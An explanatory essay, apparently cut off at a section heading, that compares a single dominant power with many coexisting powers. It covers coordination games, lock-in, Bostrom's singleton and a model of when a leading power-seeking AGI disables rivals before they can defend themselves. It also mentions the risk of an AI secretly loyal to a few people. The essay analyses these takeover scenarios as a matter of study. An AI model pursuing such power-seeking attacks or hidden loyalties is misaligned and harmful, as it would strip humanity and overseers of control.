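# Many coexisting equilibria or one dominant actor: which long-term future is safer and more stable?

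## What does it mean for several equilibria to coexist?

In the long term, a single decision-making power may control civilisation, or several states, societies or artificial intelligence (AI) systems may continue to live by different rules. Philosophers, economists, ecologists and political scientists have worked on parts of the question of which future would be safer and which would last. A single power could end wars and arms races, but if it went wrong, nobody outside it could correct it. Several powers can learn from one another, and some can survive when others fail, but they can also destroy one another or, by competing, create a world that none of them wanted.

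The comparison depends on a few terms that people don't distinguish in ordinary speech. The most basic, equilibrium, comes from game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others choose.

### A game with two stable outcomes

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep to the left or to the right. If their choices match, they pass safely and each receives a payoff of 1. Otherwise, they block each other or crash, and each receives 0. The philosophy paper *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses the same payoffs to present the game at the centre of David Lewis's 1969 theory of convention.

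| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In each cell, the first number is the first driver's payoff and the second is the second driver's. An equilibrium, short for Nash equilibrium, is a pattern of behaviour in which no participant can gain by being the only one to change. When both keep left, a driver who alone moves to the right gets 0 instead of 1, so "both left" is an equilibrium. "Both right" is one for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) calls an equilibrium strict when anyone who deviates alone loses, as happens in both of these cases. In the third and last equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin and expects a payoff of ½ whatever the other does. It is fragile because once slightly more than half of all drivers keep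 left, everyone does better by keeping left, so even more drivers do.

Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity that everyone follows, expects others to follow and prefers to follow as long as others do, where a different regularity would also have worked. Nothing in the table favours driving on the left over the right, so which side a country uses depends on its history. Once a side is established, each driver has a good reason to conform.

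An outcome can be stable for that reason without being good. In the stag hunt, another standard game, two hunters who go after a stag together get 2 each, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 for certain, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. If both hunt hare, neither gains by switching alone, so they can keep hunting hare indefinitely although both would prefer the stag. In *Social Norms*, the economist H. Peyton Young (2007) makes the same point about customs such as retribution and pushing instead of queuing. He argues that they arise from accident and precedent, and that an inefficient custom can be very hard to dislodge once people expect it.

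### Two conventions in one world

Several equilibria coexist when different parts of one world settle into different stable patterns at the same time. Britain, for example, drives on the left and France on the right. Young calls this tendency "local conformity/global diversity". Chance events push each society towards one of the available equilibria and its members then conform to it, but neighbouring societies may end up in a different one. He cites evidence from farm contracts and from experiments in which people from different societies divided a sum of money.

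The sea helps to separate the two driving conventions because it keeps most encounters between drivers local. Marginal Revolution's *Switching conventions* (2004), which summarises a book by Chris McManus, reports that island nations were less likely to switch to the right, or switched later. Canada began to move towards uniform right-hand driving in the 1920s, but Newfoundland and Labrador did not switch until 1947. Panama switched in 1943, largely because the Pan American Highway opened. These cases suggest a pattern but fall well short of a controlled comparison. India and Pakistan drive on the left without being islands, and Myanmar moved to the right to repudiate its colonial past, even though neighbouring India, Bangladesh and Thailand all drive on the left. The sea is therefore one barrier among several.

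The payoff table gives a rough idea of how local encounters need to be. Suppose that a driver in a left-keeping community has to choose one side for every journey, and that a share *m* of the cars she meets come from a right-keeping community. Her payoff is 1 − *m* if she keeps left and *m* if she changes to the right, so she stays on the left as long as *m* is below one half. If a fifth of the cars she meets are foreign, the payoffs are 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, and the local convention holds. This is partial isolation, where communities have real contact with each other but less than they have internally. The threshold changes if the foreign convention is better. If matching on the right were worth 2 instead of 1, the payoff from changing sides would be 2*m*, and she would stay on the left only while *m* was below a third. The structure of the contact network also matters, since real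 encounters are never spread this evenly.

Real drivers can also follow one rule at home and another abroad, which this arithmetic leaves out. Cars change sides as they cross the border between Guyana and Brazil at the Takutu River. Switching is more expensive for railways. *The Economics of Convention* (Young 1996) describes how New South Wales and Victoria long used different rail gauges, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch at the border. Both gauges survived for generations, and travellers and freight companies paid for the difference.

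An equilibrium in this sense is stable against people who deviate one at a time, but not against someone who can move everybody at once. Most of Austria drove on the left until Germany annexed it in 1938, and Hitler then made Czechoslovakia and Hungary drive on the right too. The Falkland Islands drove on the right during the brief Argentine occupation of 1982. Two conventions on separate islands can therefore each be self-enforcing, yet their coexistence still depends on nobody having both the power and the wish to impose one rule on both.

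### One ruler does not mean one way of life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world in which one agency has that sort of power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. The universe could hold many singletons at once if they were completely isolated, meaning too far apart ever to affect one another.

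Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. If all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would also count those cultures and their shared values together as one agency, and so as a singleton, even without a central government. A moral code could also produce a singleton if it told its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted such a code and can check who complies, the remaining people find it in their own interest to join.

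Converging cultures do not necessarily act together just because they share values. In the driving game, both players want exactly the same thing and can still collide. Two societies may also hold the same value in a way that sets them against each other, as when each wants more land for itself. Bostrom requires the moral code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, and it seems sensible to require the same of converging cultures. If they cannot act together and hold off threats, they remain a large number of similar societies.

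A singleton can also contain much variety. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose inhabitants pursue unrelated and even conflicting goals under one set of laws. A machine singleton might go almost unnoticed in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. A well-meaning singleton might maintain different societies inside itself as insurance against stagnation.

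A unipolar outcome is a lasting state of the world in which one agency holds power at the highest level. In a multipolar outcome, several independent agencies hold it. The number of agencies with ultimate power can vary independently of the number of distinct ways of life beneath them, so either outcome could include many ways of life or few.

| | One way of life | Many ways of life |
|---|---|---|
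| **One agency at the top** | A world dictatorship that imposes a single doctrine | A world republic whose regions keep their own laws and customs |
| **Several agencies at the top** | Rival states that all run on the same economic system | Independent societies, each with institutions of its own |

The lower left cell is easy to overlook. *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* quotes the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein's argument that capitalism flourished because its world economy contained "not one but a multiplicity of political systems". On his account, political division helped a single economic pattern to spread. Counting countries would therefore have badly overstated how many ways of organising economic life there were. AI could produce a similar world, with many governments and companies that all rely on copies of nearly the same system.

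Writers on AI often use these words more narrowly. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short entry by Raemon and Dakara on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* defines a singleton as a monopoly of overwhelming machine intelligence by one AI system or its owner, and a multipolar scenario as a competitive oligopoly of such systems. Inoue adds an "ecosystem" in which AI systems, people and firms depend on one another. Under the broader definitions above, that ecosystem is also multipolar if no member can overrule the rest, because depending on one another doesn't change the number of agencies.

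### A balance of power is a single equilibrium

Several great powers that hold one another in check are in one equilibrium, even though each country behaves differently. A small game from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows why. A telephone call drops, and each speaker can call back or wait. If both call, both hear a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. The game has two equilibria, and in each of them one person calls and the other waits. Those two actions together make up a single equilibrium, because each is the best choice only if the other person does their part.

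A balance of power works in this way. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz separates changes in the structure of the international system from changes inside its units, the states, and treats the number of great powers as a feature of the structure. When that number falls to two or to one, every state's way of providing for its security changes. *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (2008), which deals with the end of the Cold War, gives an example. As Russian power waned, no other country held the United States in check any longer, and balance-of-power theory led to the expectation that other states, alone or together, would restore the balance. (A sole superpower of this kind is not a singleton. If the theory is right, it cannot prevent rivals from rising.)

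A practical test of whether two arrangements are separate equilibria or parts of the same one is to imagine removing one and see whether the other changes. If one side of a military balance disappeared, the other side's position would change at once. If France vanished, British drivers would still keep left, because other British drivers do. The Cold War combined both structures, since the two blocs formed one military balance while each had an economic order with its own internal supports. A war could have ended the military balance while both economic orders were working normally. We therefore cannot use a theory about whether great powers keep the peace to determine whether different ways of life can last side by side.

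### Stable is not the same as safe

An arrangement is stable if it lasts, and safe if it avoids catastrophe, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or something comparably bad such as permanent oppression. A tyranny that nobody can remove is stable but not safe. Bostrom thinks that a singleton could be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. He also says that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and his definition requires the power to defeat threats but not good intentions.

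A world of many powers can be fairly safe in any given year and still be almost certain to be destroyed eventually. Suppose, for illustration, that such a world runs a constant 0.1 per cent risk each year of a war that kills everyone. It has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, and less than a one in twenty thousand chance of surviving ten thousand years. People living in the first of those centuries would see a long peace and might reasonably call the arrangement stable. But such a world can survive in the long run only if the annual risk falls. Whether its members can reduce the risk depends on how they deal with one another, which can't be inferred from how many of them there are.

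Lock-in is stability at its most extreme, a state of values, institutions or technology that has become very hard to leave. *What is lock-in?* collects several definitions. Under one of them, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. A narrower one, from the physicist Jess Riedel, starts from a singleton built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. If the values of that singleton do not change over time, they are locked in. *Here Are The Pathways* applies the term to features that stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer, and adds that they are typically harmful. It is better to leave harm out of the definition, because including it prejudges whether a lasting order is good.

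Over centuries, driving on the left is hardly locked in. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria uses the rule of the road to illustrate early technical choices that last and are costly to change, and says that few countries have switched sides. Marginal Revolution lists switches including Ethiopia in 1964, Iceland in 1968, Nigeria in 1972 and Ghana in 1974, and concludes nearly the opposite, that switching is easier and more common than one might have thought. Both can be right, because switching is costly but a determined government can still do it.

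A much more durable regime would have to survive the forces that have usually broken regimes up. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists several, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. AGI could weaken at least one of these, ageing and death, by making it possible to preserve entire minds, whereas writing preserves only a little of what a founder thought. The paper stresses that ultra-stable institutions could pursue any of a wide variety of values, so it gives no grounds for expecting the institutions that last to have good values.

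A world of many powers can also be locked in under the broader definition, which, unlike Riedel's, does not require a singleton. For example, rival states might each keep a dangerous arsenal because the others do. No state gains by disarming alone, so this is an equilibrium, and it may persist long after every government has come to regret it. Iceland could switch the side of the road it drove on in 1968 because one government had authority over every driver. Rival states have no authority above them, so they have to coordinate a change some other way.

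## What decides whether one actor ends up dominant?

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. He points to a long historical trend towards larger political units and to technologies that make central control easier. He also thinks somebody could gain a decisive technological lead, or people could come to want a singleton, perhaps after a disaster. A decisive lead deserves the most attention because it could produce a singleton quickly and without anyone else's consent.

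### History, technology and disaster

Bostrom says that political organisation has grown from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now multinational organisations, regional alliances and other forms of international governance, and that extrapolating this trend leads to a singleton. But the latest steps differ from the earlier ones, because a nation state can usually force a city to obey, whereas an alliance can rarely force its strongest members to. Membership of the United Nations has also grown from 51 states in 1945 to 193, largely because empires broke up. Even if the number of powers fell steadily, it might not reach one, because states have often joined together against an outside enemy, and the last remaining powers would have no outside enemy to unite against.

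The hypothesis that a singleton will eventually form gets more support from the long time available than from the trend. If a singleton can last for ever, as Bostrom thinks possible, and a divided world can turn into a singleton in any century, the chance that one has formed keeps rising. At a constant 1 per cent per century, it reaches about 63 per cent after ten thousand years. The argument fails if a divided world can become equally permanent, for example because space colonies have spread too far apart for anyone to conquer them all.

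Bostrom lists surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and AI among the technologies that might help a singleton to form. Cryptography could hinder singletons that rely on strong central control, since it lets people hide what they write and trade. But surveillance mostly helps a government against its own population, and rival governments can all acquire it. If each used it to make itself impossible to overthrow, the world might end up with a few permanent powers. One power could absorb the others only if it had an advantage they lacked.

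The powers might also create a singleton by agreement. Bostrom expects support for one to grow if problems such as arms races turn out to require one, and he thinks a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed this up. He cites the League of Nations and the United Nations as precedents, since both grew out of world wars. But the strongest states gave up little sovereignty even then. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions, so the Council can't bind any of them against their will. After a worse disaster, the strongest states might agree to give up more, or they might no longer trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

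### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate completely if it chooses. The lead required depends on what rivals can still do. A country with ten times its rival's wealth doesn't have such an advantage if the rival can destroy its cities with nuclear missiles. A much smaller lead could be decisive if it included a way to disable the missiles. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay about AI and the nuclear powers, describes a nation that gains such an advantage and can disable other militaries with minimal retaliation.

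An actor with such an advantage is not yet a singleton, because it may choose not to use the advantage. In one of the essay's scenarios, a government is the first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and uses it to give all humans a roughly equal say over the future. The United States set a partial precedent when it had the world's only nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. That monopoly was a large lead, though it may never have been decisive.

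### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of when a lead in AI turns into sole power. (They prefer a multipolar outcome, which they think safer for people.) The actors in their Lag-Attack-Defense model are AGIs that seek power and make their own plans. The leader, which appears first, tries to disable the follower before the follower can protect itself. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place. The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

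- Takeoff time, *T*, runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time, *L*, is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time, *A*, is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time, *D*, is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

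Suppose that the clock starts when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can attack at time *T* + *A*. The follower starts *L* later, so it has a defence at time *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore wins if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D*.

Takeoff time cancels out because both AGIs need the same amount of it. Whether takeoff lasts a day or ten years, it delays the attack and the defence equally. If the follower's takeoff were longer or shorter than the leader's, the difference would add to the lag or reduce it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that an "alignment tax" could cause such a difference, because the constraints that keep an AI's goals in line with human values might make it slightly less capable.

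If attack and defence take equally long, the leader wins however small its lead. The follower survives only if defending itself takes less time than the leader's attack, and the difference is greater than the follower's lag.

Nobody knows these times exactly, so the paper also treats each one as a normally distributed random variable with a mean and a standard deviation (SD). It works through two cases, in which the unit of time could be days.

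| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Lag + defence − attack | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, fast attack | 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | 57 (SD 3.3) | almost 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | −12 (SD 4.4) | about 0.003 |

The leader wins when the quantity in the fifth column is above zero. If the three times are independent, that quantity has a mean of 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 in the upper row and a standard deviation of √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3. Zero is 17 standard deviations below the mean, so the leader is practically certain to win. In the lower row, the mean is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and the standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the quantity is at least 2.75 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about 0.003.

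These answers are extreme because the standard deviations are small. It's hard to see how anyone could estimate to within a few days how long an AGI would need to disable a rival. If every standard deviation in the lower row were twice as large, the chance of a single winner would be about 0.08. With the original standard deviations and a mean lag of 27 instead of 15, the chance would be 0.5.

The paper has a less demanding method for people who can only guess which of the three times is longest. The leader is sure to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attack and defence times of only days, might put a probability of 0.92 on at least one of those conditions holding. In the remaining cases the attack takes longest and either side might win, so 0.92 is a lower bound on the chance of a single winner.

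Drawing on computer security, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that defence will take longer than attack. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker will get in. A defender that can find nearly all the flaws is much safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) finds this pattern in simple models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, where growing investment favours attack at low levels and defence at high levels. AGIs with vast resources might be well into the range that favours defence, so the security record of today's software is weak evidence about them.

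### Would the leader attack?

In the simple model, the leader attacks as soon as it can. The result depends largely on this assumption, since two powers will remain if the leader never attacks, however far ahead it is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore also consider a leader that compares attacking with coexisting. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to the leader, a failed attack 0, and coexistence with the follower *v*, somewhere in between. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* has an expected value of *p*, so the leader attacks if *p* is greater than *v*. With a 0.92 chance of success, it attacks if coexistence is worth 0.8 and holds back if coexistence is worth 0.95.

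They think *v* would usually be low, because a rival that the leader leaves alone can get in its way and may later overtake and attack it. If so, leaders would nearly always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty. But this depends on the goals of AIs that nobody has built. A leader that gained a lot from trading with its rival, or cared little about the distant future, could value peace almost as highly as victory. The paper suggests designing AIs so that unlimited power is worth little more to them than shared power, and increasing the penalty for failed attacks.

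Governments, rather than machines, might decide whether one actor ends up dominant. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts the probability that the leading project will try for sole power at two thirds. It gives such an attempt a one in four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, because a hurried project would cut corners on safety, and gives an attempt at a multipolar outcome a three in four chance of avoiding it. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly 17 per cent for a unipolar outcome, 25 per cent for a multipolar one and 58 per cent for catastrophe. These figures are one person's guesses, but they show how a multipolar outcome could be more likely than a unipolar one even if the leading project is more likely to try for sole power.

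The simple model rests on seven other assumptions. The paper relaxes the first three in the table below and discusses the rest more briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend | Little. The follower's own attack works only if *A* + *L* < *D*, and the leader may strike before it |
| Each AGI knows whether it is ahead | An AGI that may be behind has less reason to attack and more reason to defend itself |
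| There are only two AGIs | The leader has to beat every rival's defence, so a single winner is less likely |
| An attack always succeeds before a defence is ready and always fails afterwards | Relative strength matters, and so does the way capability grows during takeoff |
| There is only one round | Later rounds could overturn the result of the first |
| Neither AGI knows what the other has decided | The leader has to consider whether preparing an attack will prompt a defence |
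| The two cannot strike a bargain | Both may survive if trade is valuable and they can trust each other's promises |

Adding more AGIs probably changes the result most. An attacker has to divide its resources among several targets, and if their weaknesses differ, it needs a separate plan for each. One rival that prepares its defence in time is enough to prevent a unipolar outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not recommend more AGI projects, though, because more projects would also make it harder for people to agree never to build power-seeking AGIs, or to catch them before they do harm.

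The assumption about bargaining is harder to judge. War is destructive, so two rivals can usually find terms that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that they may still fight if each has a reason to lie about its strength, or if one of them can't be relied on to keep its word. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect both problems among AGIs. A follower that hands over resources in exchange for peace makes the leader stronger, and the leader can still attack later. If AGIs could prove that they would keep an agreement, this reasoning would be much weaker, and a leader could accept a permanent share of power without trusting anyone's good character.

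### How far apart are the leading developers?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the index for 352 days. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to hold the lead between then and June 2026. Their median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

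Companies hold the lead for longer than individual models do. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, which kept OpenAI ahead for 194 days straight. According to the news site ProPakistani, Anthropic had no leading model between one released in June 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The top scores in Epoch's table for June 2026 were close together.

| Developer | Model | Released | Score |
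|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 |

The order of the top-ranked models means little. ProPakistani reported Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, while Epoch's table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Both gaps are smaller than the uncertainty on each score, which is several points. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, which moves old scores slightly, and it warns that developers can train their models to do well on particular tests. A lead that a company keeps secret also wouldn't show up in the index.

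Some developers publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so by that comparison the gap looks wider. On either measure, many people can run models close to the best that leading developers had less than a year earlier.

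In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the effect of a lag depends on how it compares with the attack time, so even a short lag can let the leader dominate. In the case where the chance of a single winner was 0.003, the attack took 30 days and the lag was 15. With the same attack time, a lag of seven weeks would give the leader a near-certain win. The comparison is loose, because Epoch measures how long it takes for a better model to appear, while a follower only has to become good enough to defend itself. Today's leaders don't dominate because no existing model could permanently disable all its rivals in a month, and perhaps none could do it at all.

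### How a small lead could grow

A lead of several months could matter much more if AI systems took over AI research. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Two projects each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. Each takes nine months to reach the crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. The first project therefore finishes when the second is still three months short of the crossover point.

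| Month | Leading project | Project six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches human level | Below human level |
| 6 | Three months from the crossover | Reaches human level |
| 9 | Reaches the crossover | Six months from the crossover |
| 12 | Reaches strong superintelligence | Three months from the crossover |
| 15 | Superintelligent for three months | Reaches the crossover |
| 18 | Superintelligent for six months | Reaches strong superintelligence |

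The lag is six months throughout, but the gap between the two AIs' abilities becomes enormous at month 12. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. Among the recent scores, the highest rose from 150 to 161.3 between August 2025 and April 2026, about 16 points a year, or 2 points in seven weeks. If progress became ten times as fast, a seven-week lead would equal about 21 points, the same as the gap between GPT-5 and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released nine months earlier.

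Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of the takeoff doesn't matter in their simple model, because it leaves the lag, the attack time and the defence time unchanged. They concede that it would matter if the outcome depended on relative strength. That seems more realistic, since a superintelligent attacker would surely need less time against a human-level defender than against an equal.

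Faster machines can also favour the leader when attack and defence speed up equally. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example with an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, where the leader narrowly wins. If scarce resources slow both AGIs so that attack takes 150 and defence 75, the follower survives, because 150 is more than 75 + 51. Speeding up both AGIs can have the opposite effect. In the earlier case with a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the follower was almost sure to survive. If both AGIs worked twice as fast but the follower still started 15 days late, the attack would take 15 days and the defence would be ready only after 16.5.

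Followers can narrow the leader's advantage by learning from published research, hiring its staff or stealing its weights. The leader may also slow down to test its systems, or run short of the computer chips that its AI researchers need for experiments. The case for a runaway lead therefore depends on self-improvement being fast enough to outweigh these effects. We can't tell from the last three years of progress whether it would be, because people directed most of the research behind that progress.

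### One AGI project or several?

A government could also deliberately change the lag by merging its country's AI companies into one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, examines how this would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security.

A single Western project would have no Western competitors, so it would have less reason to neglect safety to stay ahead. Forethought thinks the gain might be modest. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain several projects. Competitors also have some reasons to be careful, such as wanting to look more responsible than their rivals, and they examine each other's systems for faults.

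Merging the American projects could either ease or intensify the race between the United States and China. Pooling all their computing power might give the merged project a longer lead, which it could use to proceed more cautiously. But it might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment could also be politically harder.

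It is equally uncertain whether one project would have better information security than several. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and foreign spies might attack it earlier and with more effort. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

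Forethought is most confident that a merger would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to notice and expose misconduct, and competition forces them to sell access to their best systems. A single project could keep its most capable AI for itself. It would probably work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power, and it would have a better chance of hiding an AI secretly loyal to a few people. All of this would make a coup easier. The project's designers could add checks and let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, but the people in charge could later withdraw these arrangements. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though it calls the overall question very unclear.

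The Lag-Attack-Defense model gives another reason to expect this concentration. A merger removes the nearest followers, even if the merged project works no faster than its parts did. In Epoch's June table, OpenAI and Anthropic are almost level. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the best Chinese model listed, scored slightly lower than a Google model released six months earlier. If all the American companies had been one project, its nearest rival would have been about half a year behind instead of weeks. Better security would protect that lead, because a thief who copies the weights closes the gap at once.

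One moral objection to a single dominant project is that everyone else would suddenly live at its leaders' mercy without having agreed to it, even if those leaders mean well. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could always decide to be cruel. People living under one all-powerful project would be in a similar position. The leaders might also stop being kind. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object or refuse to cooperate, and leaders with overwhelming power would no longer have to listen to anyone. Such a project would also attract people who want power for its own sake. Having several projects would reduce these dangers, although a small number of them could collude.

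The objection is weaker against a project run jointly by many countries with the informed support of their citizens, but gaining that support takes time, and AI might advance too fast to allow it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts a joint project of the nuclear powers as a multipolar outcome because no nation would dominate the others. The project could still create a singleton as Bostrom defines it. If it built a superintelligence that served all the governments and could overrule any of them, there would be a single agency at the highest level of power, and the governments would depend on its design to keep it serving them all.

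## Does dividing a civilisation into parts make it likelier to survive?

In a divided world, some communities may survive when others fail, and the survivors can rebuild. Ecologists have found that whether this keeps a species alive depends as much on the rebuilding as on the separation.

### How butterflies outlive their meadows

Some butterflies live in small groups, each around its own meadow. They fly poorly, and a storm, a disease of their food plants or one bad breeding season can wipe out a whole group. Every group eventually dies out, but the species persists. Newberry's essay *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* explains why ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or something equally irreversible). The wind occasionally carries a butterfly to a meadow that has lost its group, where a new group starts. Ecologists call such a collection of groups a metapopulation.

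The ecologist Richard Levins described this process in 1969 with a single equation. Let *p* be the share of meadows that have butterflies, *e* the rate at which an occupied meadow loses its group, and *c* the rate at which each group sends out founders. The founders land at random, so a fraction 1 − *p* of them reach an empty meadow. The occupied share therefore changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *cp*(1 − *p*) − *ep*.

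The first term is resettlement and the second is loss. They balance when *c*(1 − *p*) = *e*, which gives a stable share of

*p* = 1 − *e*/*c*.

When *p* is above this share, founders find too few empty meadows to make up for the losses, so *p* falls, and when it is below, they find more than enough, so *p* rises. If *c* is no larger than *e*, no positive share balances the two terms, and the species dies out however many meadows it starts with. The species therefore survives only if an average group, when there is plenty of empty land, founds more than one new group before it dies.

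The condition is stricter if disasters ruin the land as well as killing its inhabitants. If a share *d* of the meadows becomes permanently uninhabitable, founders who land there fail to start new groups, and survival requires *c*(1 − *d*) > *e*. A species that resettles three times as fast as it loses groups would die out once two thirds of its meadows had gone, even if the remaining third were undamaged.

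People have sometimes resettled a place after its earlier inhabitants were gone. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, mention the Pitcairn Islands in the Pacific, where an early population died out and a later one has lasted about 200 years. The islands are inhabited today only because people survived elsewhere and had ships to reach them.

### What ten settlements can gain

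Suppose that a civilisation consists of ten settlements, and that each faces a constant hazard that gives it an average life of ten centuries. While all ten are standing, the first loss comes after one century on average. The next takes 10/9 of a century, because only nine are left to fall, and so on until the last survivor, which lasts another ten centuries on average. The total is

10 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 29 centuries.

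Division alone makes the civilisation last only about three times as long as a single settlement would. Ten more settlements would add about seven centuries.

In this version of the model, survivors can resettle empty sites. Each settlement sends out an expedition once every 333 years on average, three times the rate at which a settlement falls. The expedition goes to one of the ten sites at random and founds a new settlement if the site is empty. Levins's equation gives a stable share of 1 − 1/3, so about two thirds of the sites are usually occupied. The equation assumes an unlimited number of sites, so it leaves out the possibility that every settlement falls through bad luck. With ten sites that will eventually happen, but only after about 55,000 years on average.

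| Number of sites | No resettlement | Resettlement at three times the rate of loss | The same, with a 1 per cent chance per century of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 centuries | 88 centuries | 49 centuries |
| 10 | 29 centuries | 550 centuries | 87 centuries |
| 20 | 36 centuries | 26,000 centuries | 100 centuries |

If every site starts occupied, doubling the number of sites from ten to twenty adds little to expected survival without resettlement, but multiplies it almost fifty times with resettlement. With more sites, there is less chance that all of them will be empty at once.

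The last column adds an event that destroys every settlement at once, leaving nobody to resettle them. The event arrives after 100 centuries on average, so expected survival cannot exceed that, however many settlements there are. With twenty settlements, halving the chance of the event would nearly double the civilisation's expected life, while adding more settlements would barely extend it.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly separate parts. If two diesel pumps each fail to start one time in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about 11 times in 10,000. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators.

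Societies can share causes of failure that are hard to notice. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) points to satellite navigation, undersea cables, the Panama Canal and Taiwanese semiconductors, which many countries need but can't repair or replace at home. Copies of one AI system could become another such dependency. The number of independent countries is therefore only an upper limit on how many parts would fail independently.

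### Starting from the danger

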